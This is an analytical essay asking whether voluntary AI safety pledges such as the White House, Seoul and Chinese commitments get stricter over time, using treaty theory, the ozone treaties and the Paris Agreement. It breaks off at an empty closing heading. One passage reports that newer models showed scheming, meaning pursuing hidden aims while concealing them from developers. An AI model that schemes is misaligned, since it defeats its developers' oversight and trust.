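# Do voluntary AI safety pledges get stricter over time?

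## The pledges, and what it means for one to deepen

Voluntary AI safety commitments are public promises by AI companies, and sometimes governments, to test, secure or hold back AI systems in ways that no law requires. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day. Companies have signed several rounds of these commitments since 2023. Officials presented the early rounds as a beginning, which raises the question of whether companies promised more in later rounds.

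### The main pledges

In July 2023 the Biden administration announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments. The companies promised to red-team their new models (having people attack them to find dangerous behaviour), share information about risks, guard unreleased model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) against theft, and reward outsiders who report flaws. They also promised to mark AI-generated sound and images, publish reports on what each major new model can and cannot do, prioritise research on societal risks, and build AI that helps with problems like cancer and climate change.

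The reports were to include the results of safety tests, but the companies did not say what they would do if a model tested badly. Ee and O'Brien pointed out in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the companies had not said how red-teaming would affect a decision to release a model. The companies also had not agreed on when a company should let anyone download its models' weights.

Three months later the G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, published the *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* (2023). Its eleven actions cover many of the same topics and add international technical standards and protections for personal data and intellectual property. The G7 governments called the code voluntary guidance and a "living document", and promised to develop ways to monitor whether organisations follow it. Inflection,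 one of the seven White House signatories, described the code in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as a way to extend the American promises to the rest of the world.

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, were more definite. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which the severe risks from a model would become intolerable. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep its risks below those thresholds. Each company chooses its own thresholds, with input from governments and others it trusts.

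Only one Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, signed at Seoul. In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024). Under its six headings, they promised to set up safety teams, test models before release, protect data, secure their infrastructure, disclose models' limitations and research frontier risks. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, found some of the language identical to the Seoul text. He also found that the two differed in emphasis, with the Seoul signatories agreeing to draw red lines and plan what to do if they were crossed, and the Chinese companies going into more detail on data and infrastructure security.

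Newer pledges include a White House accord of September 2026 and the ten Dumfries House Principles, which several leading developers had accepted by early December 2026. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the accord's six signatories. LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that it is unclear whether the Dumfries House Principles bind anyone.

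### What a safety framework contains

A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it will test its most capable models for severe risks and what it will do if it finds them. METR, an organisation that studies and tests AI models, introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. By December 2025 twelve companies had one.

The core of most frameworks is what the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls an if-then commitment. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice make and use a biological weapon, the company will tighten its security, restrict what the model can do for users and monitor its use. The company writes down both the condition and the response before it has a finished model it would like to sell.

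Beyond that shared core, the documents vary considerably. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the twelve. All describe safeguards for deployed models, and eleven describe measures to protect the weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give conditions for halting a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. The consequences of a bad test result also differ. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues tabulate, Meta would not release a model at its "high" risk level and would stop developing one at its "critical" level. Nvidia's highest tier calls for a detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee. Companies also rewrite these documents, and *Silent Revision* (2026) measures how many of the changes they disclose.

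### Measuring depth

A useful measure of how much a pledge demands comes from an argument about treaties. By the mid-1990s, a number of legal scholars and political scientists had observed that states mostly keep their international agreements with little threat of punishment, and had concluded that punishment matters little. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied with a story about school orchestras. A school board member attends concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent. She hears equally few mistakes in both and decides that rehearsals are a waste of money, overlooking that the orchestras with fewer rehearsals may have switched to easier music. States also choose which treaties they sign, so a good record of compliance may show only that they promised what they were going to do anyway.

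Downs and colleagues measured an agreement's depth by how far it requires a state to depart from what it would have done without one. Ideally, they wrote, depth would be the share of the benefits of perfect cooperation that an agreement captures, but those benefits are hard to identify. By their practical definition, some famous treaties were shallow. The SALT II arms agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union allowed the number of nuclear weapons to rise by 50 to 70 percent, in line with what both governments were already planning.

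The definition also applies to AI pledges, and it is just as hard to know what a company would have done otherwise. Downs and colleagues suggested two rough substitutes: what the party was doing when it signed, or where its behaviour was already heading. The pledges also contain hints. The White House document describes red-teaming as essential for building successful products, and the companies promised to treat unreleased weights as core intellectual property. A business has its own reasons to do both. The promise to use AI to address society's great challenges is close to a description of the product. Publishing safety test results gives material to critics and rivals, so that pledge was probably deeper.

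The same pledge can also be deeper for one signatory than for another. Anthropic and OpenAI had both published safety frameworks in 2023, so promising in May 2024 to publish one required little new work from them, but it required substantial work from a company that had none.

Some simple notation helps here. Let B stand for what a company would do anyway, P for what it promises, and R for what the risk requires. Then

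D = P − B

G = R − P

D is the depth of the pledge. G is the gap, meaning what adequate practice would still require if the company kept its pledge exactly. When we add them, P cancels and D + G = R − B, the distance between ordinary and adequate practice. If that distance grows faster than the depth, the gap must grow too.

Take an invented company that promises a certain number of expert-days of testing before each major release.

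| Year | Would do anyway (B) | Promises (P) | Risk requires (R) | Depth (D) | Gap (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 14 | 20 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 12 | 18 | 30 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 | 14 | 22 | 42 | 8 | 20 |

The company deepens its pledge every year, so anyone who followed only its announcements would see steady progress. But the models also become capable of more kinds of harm, each of which needs testing, and the gap between the testing pledged and the testing needed more than triples.

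Suppose the company had left its promise at 14 days. By the third year it would be doing 14 days of testing anyway, so the depth would have fallen to zero and the gap would be 28 days. If it had instead raised the promise to 18 days while its ordinary practice rose to 17, the new text would look stricter, but its depth would have dropped from four days to one.

Few real promises can be measured in units as simple as days, and R is especially hard to estimate because experts disagree about how large the risks are. P has to measure what the promise actually holds the company to. A promise of 22 days of testing "where appropriate" counts as fewer than 22 days, and a promise that an outsider checks counts as more than the same promise taken on trust. A pledge deepens whenever D rises, whether through stricter terms, firmer duties or real checking.

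### How the same words can ask for more, or less

As models become more capable, an old pledge can become more demanding without any change to its text. An if-then commitment requires almost nothing of a developer while its condition is far from being met. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers announced that new models had triggered early warnings, or that they could not rule out a dangerous capability. These developers applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

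How strict a threshold remains depends heavily on what it uses for comparison. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, sets a threshold for models that give novices meaningful help towards a known biological or chemical threat beyond the tools available in 2021. That baseline is fixed. If it were updated to the latest tools, each new model would be compared with last year's chatbots, and its added help could look small every time even as the total grew large. Microsoft's baseline does change. Its lowest risk tier for weapons of mass destruction covers models that offer only information "already publicly available", so more answers qualify as more information becomes public.

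The scope of a pledge can drift in the same way. Where the White House commitments mention particular models, they apply only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples. If that means the frontier of July 2023, the pledge covers more models every year, but if it means the frontier on the day of each release, those commitments don't cover a new model that is only the second best in the world. The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a level of capability that was in scope in 2024 falls out of scope once the most advanced models surpass it, however dangerous it remains.

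A pledge whose wording stays the same can also cover a smaller share of the danger as models gain new capabilities, so a company could follow it fully and still miss a new problem. When OpenAI published its first framework in December 2023, its latest public model was GPT-4. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'*, observed that about a year later the company's o1 and o3 models were well ahead of GPT-4 and had revealed capabilities that the framework did not address, such as scheming, in which a model pursues its own aims while hiding them from its developers.

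### Where a pledge can go

Once signed, a pledge can deepen, ossify, be diluted or be replaced by law. It ossifies when its wording stays the same while the risks it addresses change. The gap then usually widens, and depth tends to fall as ordinary practice catches up. Its makers dilute it, and reduce its depth, when they remove terms, narrow them or leave more to their own discretion. The seven White House companies planned for replacement by law, intending their promises to hold until regulation covered substantially the same issues.

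Replacing a pledge with a law does not necessarily deepen the commitment. A legislature can copy a shallow promise into a statute, and companies will then be legally required to do what they were already doing. Parts of a single document can also change in opposite directions. Several developers added sections on manipulation or misaligned models to their frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. A company that did so while loosening its conditions for halting development would have deepened one part of its pledge and weakened another.

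Such changes are easiest to find in a pledge's text, but the text alone can mislead. Conduct matters at least as much, because a company can tighten its wording without testing more rigorously, or the reverse. There is little evidence about conduct. Bengio and colleagues note that outsiders have made few assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks and that no standard external audit exists. They also cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly.

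The list of signatories can change too. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) gained new names in February 2025, and MLex (2025) reported that they included the chipmaker Nvidia, the Californian start-up Magic and the Chinese developer 01.ai. Adding signatories widens a pledge, which may matter a great deal, particularly if they build powerful models, but it does not deepen the terms for existing signatories.

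### Stepping stone or dead end

The people who arranged the early pledges generally described them as preliminary steps. The White House called its commitments "only a first step" towards binding obligations. The G7 governments asked organisations to follow their code of conduct while they worked on more lasting rules. At Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*. Singer hoped that American and Chinese companies could put up "temporary scaffolding" until their governments set up something permanent.

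That hope has a precedent. In 2019 and 2020, working groups of the same Chinese industry alliance drew up voluntary recommendations and a self-discipline pledge. Singer traces China's later regulations on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes to those recommendations.

Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, whom Downs and colleagues were criticising, give a more general argument for optimism. They held that states seldom make a calculated decision to defy an agreement. More often the terms are ambiguous, the state lacks the capacity to comply, or circumstances change. Technical help, openness and better procedures for settling disputes can address many of these problems. If AI companies are like those states, a vague first pledge is no great obstacle, since everyone will learn from practice and discussion how to write a better one.

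People who expect voluntary pledges to stall doubt that practice with easy promises makes hard ones easier to keep. Downs and colleagues modelled two countries that each start with tariffs of 100 percent and agree to cut them. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a cut of 5 percent. Larger cuts need longer punishments, because the temptation to cheat rises faster than the benefit of cooperating, and even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The numbers are specific to this example, but the reasoning also applies to AI pledges. A company gains little by breaking a promise to do slightly more testing, but it could gain a great deal by breaking a promise to withhold a valuable model while its rivals release theirs, and a voluntary pledge carries no legal penalty. On this view, promises will stay close to what companies would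 do anyway. They might even do harm if legislators mistake them for a solution. Ee and O'Brien wondered in 2023 whether the White House commitments would prove "a building block for or a blocker to regulation".

Both camps can accept that companies have kept many of their promises. They disagree about whether making an easy promise changes what a company will agree to next. If signing builds skills, trust and public expectations, P can rise faster than B in later rounds. Otherwise, P will track B, and pledges will tighten only as fast as the industry's usual practices do.

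The history of trade gives some support to each side. Downs and colleagues counted trade and European integration as the best examples of cooperation that steadily deepened. But enforcement grew as trade cooperation deepened. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main postwar trade treaty, a country that lost a dispute could veto the ruling, and members used sanctions only once. When members agreed to much more demanding terms in the 1990s, they also created the World Trade Organization, made its rulings take effect unless every member objected, and made retaliation close to automatic.

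## Starting with many parties or with strict terms

European integration began with few members and trade cooperation with many, yet both deepened steadily. Six states founded the European Community, partly because other Western European governments did not want to integrate as far. Twenty-three states founded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) in 1947. They invited countries widely and admitted India, one of the most protectionist in the world.

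Political scientists disagree about whether agreements work better when they start with many parties or with strict terms. In a broad-then-deep process, many parties sign easy terms and tighten them later. In a deep-then-broad process, a few willing parties adopt strict terms and admit others later. The Seoul commitments, which had sixteen original signatories, look like a broad start.

### Admitting the strictest first

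Downs, Rocke and Barsoom argued in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998) that "large multilaterals that start out small will tend to become deeper" than those that begin with many members.

In the model used by Downs and colleagues, each state prefers some level of policy, such as how much pollution to allow into a shared sea, and members vote on one level for all of them. Under simple majority voting, they adopt the level that the median member prefers, because any other proposal would lose a vote against it. Gilligan (2004) illustrates this with eleven states in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* If all eleven join, they adopt the policy that the sixth strictest wants, but if only the five strictest join, they adopt the one that the third strictest wants. Downs and colleagues assumed a two-thirds majority instead, but they also advise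 starting with the committed states and admitting others only as they become willing to accept a strict policy.

Suppose five AI developers want a common rule for testing new models, and they prefer strictness levels of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8. If everyone must consent, the rule will be 1, because the least willing developer will refuse anything stricter. If they decide by majority vote, it will be 3. If the two strictest form a club, they can settle on 6, the most that both will accept.

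To see how deep each arrangement is, suppose also that each developer would test at its preferred level without a rule, and that strict developers would still do so under a rule looser than they prefer.

| Arrangement | Rule | Developers covered | Total rise in strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus among all five | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Majority vote among all five | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Club of the two strictest | 6 | 2 | 0 |
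| The same club after the other three accept 6 | 6 | 5 | 12 |

The club has the strictest rule, but the rule changes nothing at first because both members were already testing at 6 or more. It might raise their testing if each had been holding back for fear that the other would not match it. Nearly all the benefit of starting small comes later, when the other three raise their testing by 3, 4 and 5 points.

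Those three would not accept 6 now, but their preferences could change. A serious incident or cheaper tests might persuade the developer at 3 that 6 is about right. Three of the five would then want at least 6, and a majority vote would keep the rule there even after everyone joined. Without such a change, letting all five in and voting again would lower the rule to 3.

The founders could also make their rule hard to loosen. If any change needs a two-thirds majority, which means four votes out of five, the three lenient developers cannot weaken the rule by themselves. But the same voting requirement limits how strict the rule becomes if all five start together with no rule and tighten it gradually. Four of them will vote to go as far as 2, but only three want to go further, so they stop there. The same developers, with the same preferences and voting requirement, can therefore end up at 2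 or at 6 depending on who joins first.

A lenient developer may still join a club whose rule it dislikes if the benefits of membership outweigh the unwanted strictness. Suppose a developer loses one unit for each point of unwanted strictness, so the three outsiders would lose 3, 4 and 5 units by accepting a strictness of 6. If a new member gains two units for every developer already inside, joining the original pair brings 4 units, which is enough to attract the developer at 3. Joining the club of three then brings 6 units, which attracts the developer at 2, and joining the club of four brings 8, which attracts the last. But if a new member gains only one unit per existing member, joining the pair brings 2 units against a loss of at least 3, and nobody joins.

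Members also have to be able to exclude outsiders from the benefits. Gilligan points out that a state can charge each trading partner a different tariff, but it can't emit a different amount of a pollutant for each country. AI testing is more like pollution, because if a developer stops its model from helping someone make a weapon, people everywhere are safer, including the staff and customers of companies that made no pledge. A club of careful developers would therefore need a separate reward for members, such as easier access to government contracts.

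Some later work supports starting small. Chacha and Nussipov argue in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements* that large groups negotiating a first agreement have more varied preferences, which discourages depth. They expect this problem to disappear in follow-up agreements. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* presents a model in which a small coalition can grow large over time. It contrasts narrow agreements that are deep and long-lived with broad ones that are shallow and short-lived.

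The drawback of starting with strict terms and few parties is that outsiders can do as they please until they join. In AI, the developers that least want to test their models may well be the ones whose models most need testing.

### How the ozone treaty tightened

Governments often begin environmental cooperation with a general convention and put the detailed duties in later protocols and annexes, as Gehring describes. The ozone treaties are the most successful example. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments agreed to cooperate on research and share information, but they did not limit any chemical. The Montreal Protocol, signed on 16 September 1987, required industrial countries to halve their consumption of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were used in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s.

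The parties then tightened the terms quickly. In London in 1990, they agreed to end CFC consumption by 2000. In Copenhagen in 1992, they moved the date up to 1996 for industrial countries. They also kept adding chemicals, and the treaty now covers about 100 substances and has 198 parties, according to *World Ozone Day* (Banerjee, 2025). DeSombre notes that when the parties began negotiating, they were unsure how bad the damage was and how much it would cost to prevent.

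The protocol included procedures for tightening its controls. According to the Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace*, parties report data every year and review the controls at least every four years, after panels of scientific, technical and economic experts report. A two-thirds majority can tighten the controls on chemicals already listed for every party, including those that voted against the change. Adding new chemicals requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. DeSombre, writing when the protocol had 170 parties, found that only some of them had joined the amendments.

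The parties also restricted trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. According to *Lessons from Ozone* (2026), these restrictions had made staying out expensive by the early 1990s, because the treaty by then covered so much of the world economy. Poorer countries got easier terms, which Gallagher's *The "New" Montreal Protocol and the Future of International Law* (1992) lists among the protocol's main provisions.

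Supporters of starting small can also claim much of this history. According to Jehn (2026), Canada, Finland, Norway, Sweden and the United States regulated before there was a global deal, while Japan, France, Italy, the United Kingdom and the Soviet Union, all major producers, resisted. When the protocol took effect in 1989, only 29 states and the European Community belonged to it. Gilligan nevertheless counts it as a broad start, because those members accounted for 82 percent of the world's CFC consumption. That share matters more for the ozone layer than the number of governments. By the same reasoning, the number of companies that sign an AI pledge is a weaker measure of its breadth than the share of the most capable models they build.

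Industry's change of position was important, but accounts differ on what caused it. Jehn writes that the major producers backed a phase-out only after they had found substitutes, and that the chemical company DuPont pushed for regulation because it was well placed to sell them. *Lessons from Ozone* puts the rules first: DuPont had said for years that alternatives were technically impossible, then announced that it had some shortly after governments signed the protocol. Both accounts may be partly right, since a company can know that a substitute is feasible long before it has a reason to bring it to market. The order matters for anyone hoping to repeat the success, because governments can act before industry is ready if rules lead companies to produce substitutes, but may have to wait if substitutes must come first.

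The replacement chemicals, hydrofluorocarbons, turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The parties responded with the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits them too.

### Tariff rounds and soft law

GATT's founders made up about 60 percent of the world's market economies and a much larger share of its trade. Its members held eight rounds of negotiations between 1947 and 1994, cutting tariffs and extending the rules to new subjects. In the 1970s, the whole membership could not agree on rules about matters such as subsidies and product standards, so the willing members signed separate codes that were stricter than the general rules. The round that ended in 1994 made several of those codes binding on all members. Trade lawyers call such partial deals plurilateral, and *Plurilateralism* (2025) describes them as a way for some members of a wider body to go ahead in a single sector.

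This approach worked less well after the World Trade Organization (WTO) replaced GATT in 1995. *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* observes that the WTO's members reached no major agreement in its first twenty years. The WTO had far more members than GATT had started with, and it normally decides by consensus, so its record fits Downs and colleagues' warning. But countries had already made the easy cuts by then, and a smaller group might also have struggled with the hard ones.

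Easy terms can also be useful even if they never get stricter. In standard economic models of environmental treaties, only small coalitions hold together, and they achieve little. Finus (2004), in *Modesty Pays*, notes that some real treaties are larger and more successful than those in the models, and examines when modest terms achieve more than strict ones because more countries join.

In *Pathways to international cooperation*, the legal scholar Kenneth Abbott and the political scientist Duncan Snidal (2009) explain why states might choose weak agreements on the way to strong ones. Governments may not know how serious a problem is, what their partners can deliver or how people at home will react. A vague or non-binding agreement lets each government commit only as far as it is comfortable and learn more before going further. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard vs. Soft Law*, summarise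 the routes that Abbott and Snidal identify. States can make a general convention more precise, admit more members to a small agreement, turn a non-binding text into binding law, or combine these routes. Admitting more members to a small agreement is deep-then-broad, meaning that strict terms come first and more parties join later, so Abbott and Snidal do not entirely favour either starting point.

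Under one definition, hard law is binding, precise and open to interpretation by a third party such as a court. Soft law is weaker in at least one of these respects. The Vienna Convention was binding but vague. The Seoul commitments are fairly specific in places, but no law enforces them and no outside body interprets them. Companies could make their thresholds more precise without accepting outside interpretation, or accept it while keeping the thresholds vague.

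Abbott and Snidal wrote that soft law "is sometimes designed as a way station to harder legalization", but that it is often preferable on its own terms. Shaffer and Pollack are more doubtful that soft law leads to hard law. They argue that the two build on each other mainly when powerful states agree and have little conflict over how to divide the burdens and benefits. When those states disagree, each may promote whichever rules suit it, and may use a new soft agreement to undermine an existing hard one. Their main example is the dispute between the United States and the European Union over genetically modified food.

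AI companies have many reasons to disagree about the terms of a pledge. A requirement to run expensive tests costs a small developer more, relative to its size, than a large one. A limit on releasing model weights would hurt companies that give their models away and might help those that sell access to theirs. A company that expects to lose from a strict pledge can sign an easier one and advertise that instead.

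### Separate obligations for each party

Gilligan argues that breadth need not come at the expense of depth. He traces the supposed trade-off to an assumption that all members must adopt the same policy. Suppose two states on a shared sea want clean water and a third does not much care. The two can set low limits for themselves and give the third a higher limit that is still below what it now emits. Loosening the two states' own limits would not make the third more willing to join, because it wants to keep its own factories running and would be happy to see its neighbours' closed.

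He builds a formal model to test this. Let *zᵢ* be the pollution that state *i* would choose to emit and *xᵢ* what it does emit. Its welfare is

Uᵢ = −(xᵢ − zᵢ)² − Σ xⱼ²

where the sum runs over all the other states. A state loses when it emits less than it would like, and when others emit anything at all. Because of the squares, a small cut costs a state little and a deep one costs it a lot, and other states gain most when the heaviest polluter cuts back. One state proposes a limit for each state it invites. If they all accept, the treaty takes effect. If any refuses, there is no treaty in that period and bargaining continues. Once there is a treaty, members punish a cheater by going back to their old emissions for a while.

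Gilligan then works through a case with five states. Four would each emit 1 unit if left alone, and the fifth would emit 2.

| | Proposer | Each of the other three light polluters | Heavy polluter | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No treaty | 1 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| Treaty without the heavy polluter | 0.465 | 0.333 | 2 | 3.465 |
| Treaty with all five | 0.514 | 0.11 | 1.34 | 2.182 |

Bringing in the heavy polluter cuts total pollution by more than a third. Its cut gives three of the light polluters a reason to cut their emissions much further. The proposer uses its bargaining position to make slightly smaller cuts itself.

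The European Union fits this argument fairly well. For monetary union, where countries must share one money supply, governments set strict economic conditions for joining and talked of a "hard core" that would go first. In other areas, the Union has often deepened integration while adding members. Gilligan suggests that its shift from requiring identical rules towards having members recognise each other's rules may have been a way to escape the trade-off.

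The ozone treaty is a weaker example of separate obligations than Gilligan implies. He cites it because the United States, Japan and Canada each ended up with a different amount of pollution. But industrial countries had to cut by the same percentage, and he treats a rule that every state contribute the same percentage of its national income as an identical policy. The treaty's real flexibility was the extra time it gave poorer countries.

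Free riding is a bigger problem for the argument. In the five-state case, the heavy polluter would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from its neighbours' cuts without making any. It signs only because its refusal would stop everyone else from cutting. Gilligan acknowledges this limitation, since real treaties usually take effect once enough states have ratified them. Holdouts have less reason to join the more willing a group is to go ahead without them.

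Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, observe that offering every state the same agreement is wasteful because compliance costs differ between states, but that tailored agreements take more work to negotiate. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that depth has several dimensions. An agreement might use loose targets to attract members and still require all of them to report thoroughly.

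### What to expect after Seoul

If Downs and colleagues are right, companies will find it hard to tighten the common text of the Seoul commitments. Nobody can outvote a company that signed voluntarily, so the least willing developer sets the rule, much as in the consensus case in the example. Organisers could write a stricter text, but reluctant companies could stay with the old one. Stricter terms would then be more likely to come from a new, smaller group. The White House accord of September 2026, with six signatories, is small enough to be such a group. To work as the model describes, it would also need terms that others resist today but would later have some reason to accept.

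Abbott and Snidal's reasoning gives more hope that pledges will get stricter. In 2024, companies and governments were still working out how to test for dangerous capabilities, and easy terms let them sign before they knew what they could promise. As testing improves, the thresholds should become more precise, and signatories should be more willing to accept outside checks. If tests improve for several years but the promises stay vague, uncertainty was probably not the main obstacle to stricter terms.

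Gilligan's model most closely resembles the Seoul commitments, because each company sets its own thresholds. A cautious developer does not have to loosen its safety framework when a less cautious one signs. But the states in his model bargain over their limits, and each accepts a lower one because the others do. The Seoul text contains no such exchange, and no company tightens its thresholds in return for a rival doing the same. This makes it easy to add signatories, but gives existing ones little reason to adopt stricter thresholds.

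At Seoul, 27 countries agreed to develop shared thresholds, a step towards a single standard. Outsiders could check a shared threshold more easily, and a company could not choose a convenient one for itself. But it would again be hard to have both many parties and strict terms, because every government and company in the group would have a stake in how strict the threshold was.

Some writers have applied parts of this debate to AI. Singer's hope for temporary scaffolding is a version of the soft-law route. Schwab, in a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws a different lesson from the ozone treaty, arguing that the Paris climate agreement failed in part because countries could leave without penalty. Schwab says an AI treaty should penalize staying out, for example through conditions on market access or links to legal liability. The club of two in the example faced the same problem,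 since outsiders joined only if membership was worth enough to them.

### What ozone had that AI lacks

AI most resembles CFCs in its number of producers. A few companies build the most capable models, much as a few countries dominated CFC production, so a pledge could cover most frontier development without hundreds of signatures. But it would have to include the leading Chinese developers, most of which did not sign the Seoul commitments. AI is also harder to control, because anyone with suitable computers can copy and run a model once its developer has published the weights, while making CFCs takes a chemical plant.

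The producers' incentives differ too. Anthropic and OpenAI would lose far more from a rule that kept frontier models off the market than DuPont stood to lose from a ban on CFCs, because frontier models are most of their business, while DuPont sold many other chemicals.

For some risks, AI has a rough equivalent of DuPont's substitutes. A model with good safeguards against helping people build weapons can still do nearly everything that ordinary customers want. A company that builds such safeguards better than its rivals could profit from a rule requiring them, and might lobby for it. But a company that cannot make a new model safe has no such substitute. It would have to keep selling an older model while its rivals sold better ones. The Seoul signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model in this situation. As happened with hydrofluorocarbons, a solution to one problem can also create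 another. For example, monitoring users more closely to prevent misuse could threaten their privacy.

Voluntary AI safety pledges include almost no trade measures. Companies that sign a pledge cannot close markets to those that refuse. Governments could do so by requiring a safety framework from any company that sells AI services in their country, but companies would then be obeying a law rather than keeping a voluntary pledge. Such a law would also be harder to enforce against a downloadable file than against a shipment of refrigerators.

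Measurement is perhaps the hardest part of the ozone treaty for AI pledges to reproduce. Parties to the treaty could calculate how much of each chemical they produced and weight it by the damage it does to the ozone layer. That gave them a number to halve, then cut to zero, and made cheating easier to spot. AI developers have no accepted unit of danger. A pledge could set targets for things they can measure, such as the computing power used in training or the days spent on tests, but a developer could meet those targets and still release a dangerous model.

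## Pledge-and-review in the Paris Agreement

The Paris Agreement, adopted in December 2015, is the best-known attempt to start with easy pledges and tighten them on a schedule. Its predecessor, the Kyoto Protocol of 1997, set absolute emission targets only for developed countries. After years of argument over whether a new treaty should prescribe targets, governments agreed in Warsaw in 2013 that each country would write its own. By the end of October 2015, 147 parties responsible for 86 percent of global emissions had submitted targets, according to Rajamani's *Ambition and Differentiation in the 2015 Paris Agreement*.

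The Paris Agreement is an unusually pure example of a broad-then-deep design. Nearly every country joined, and none had to promise a particular cut in emissions. Commitments were supposed to tighten through pledge-and-review, a system in which each party sets its own target, reports on it and is asked at fixed intervals to set a stronger one.

### The five-year cycle

Each country writes its own climate pledge, which the treaty calls a nationally determined contribution. Article 4.2 of the UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* requires every party to prepare a pledge, submit it and pursue measures aimed at meeting it, but does not require the party to meet it. Rajamani, who advised the drafting team in Paris, calls these duties obligations of conduct rather than of result. The European Union and small island states had wanted countries to be legally bound to implement or achieve their pledges, but the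 United States, China and India, among others, refused.

Countries also choose what kind of pledge to make. Some promise an absolute cut in emissions, while others promise to adopt climate-friendly policies. Many poorer countries add conditional targets, which they will meet only if they receive outside support. (These differ from the conditional pledges of AI companies, which depend on what rivals do.)

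Under Article 4.3, each new pledge "will represent a progression" beyond the country's current one and reflect its highest possible ambition. The drafters used "will" here but "shall" for the duties to prepare and submit a pledge, so the rule reads more like a firm expectation than an order. Nobody has the power to reject a pledge that falls short. Article 4.11 lets a country adjust its pledge at any time "with a view to enhancing its level of ambition", but some governments worried during the negotiations that others would weaken theirs.

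A country can also pass the progression test while cutting emissions more slowly. Suppose it emits 100 units in 2020 and pledges to reach 80 by 2030, a cut of two units a year. It then pledges to reach 78 by 2035. The second target is lower than the first, so it counts as a progression, but the country has to cut only 0.4 units a year between 2030 and 2035.

Article 13 requires countries to report their emissions and their progress towards their pledges. Technical experts review the reports, and other governments then question the country in a session called the facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress. Countries must take part, but the article rules out punishment. UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), a draft decision for the November 2026 climate conference, lists 140 first reports, 112 expert reviews and 80 countries in the questioning stage.

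Under Article 14, governments hold a global stocktake every five years to compare their collective progress with the treaty's temperature goals. It does not assess individual countries. They finished the first in 2023 and will finish the second in 2028. After each stocktake, countries must submit new pledges informed by its results. A committee can help countries that fall behind, but it cannot penalise them.

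The binding duties are therefore nearly all procedural. A country breaks the treaty if it submits no pledge or no report, but probably not if it submits a weak pledge and misses it.

### What is supposed to push targets up

Supporters of the design expect political and economic pressure to push countries toward stronger targets, since the law does not force them to adopt them. Peer pressure is the most direct kind. A government that must publish its numbers and answer questions about them will find a weak target embarrassing. It can also see whether other countries are doing their share, which makes it less worried that free riders will benefit if it sets a stronger target.

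Pressure also comes from inside each country. Campaigners can hold a government to its published target, and courts may be able to do the same if the target is written into law. Of the 64 parties covered by the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), 41 percent cited climate acts, laws or decrees that support their pledges. Climate policy also creates lobbies, since companies that build wind farms or electric cars will want a stricter next target.

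Falling technology costs should also help. When solar power gets cheaper, a government can promise more without asking more of its voters. But cheaper solar also raises B, what the country would do anyway, so a pledge that looks stricter may be no deeper.

The political scientist Thomas Hale combined several of these ideas in *Catalytic Cooperation* (2020). Hale argues that some countries will cut emissions first, because many cuts bring local benefits, such as cleaner air, and because countries differ in how much they want to act. Their early action can then make later action cheaper for everyone else. Many theories of climate treaties leave much of this out, because they treat cutting emissions like paying into a common fund, which everyone would rather leave to others. On Hale's view, an institution should spend less effort policing free riders and more on helping the first movers and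 spreading the benefits of what they learn.

The number of countries that adopt a clean technology can depend on how much each adoption lowers its cost. In an invented example, five countries value the technology at 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 units, and it costs the first adopter 9. At that cost, only the first country adopts it. If each adoption lowers the cost by 2 units, the second country faces a cost of 7 and adopts too, the third faces 5, and eventually all five adopt. If each adoption lowers the cost by only half a unit, the second country faces a cost of 8.5, and no other country adopts.

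Hale's account also shows why depth is hard to measure. In the first version of the example, the last country adopts the technology because it is worth having, so a pledge to adopt it would have a depth of zero by the time it was made. But other countries' early pledges may have made the technology cheap. A process can work by raising B for everyone, and anyone who looked only at one country's latest pledge would miss that effect.

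### Testing review in experiments

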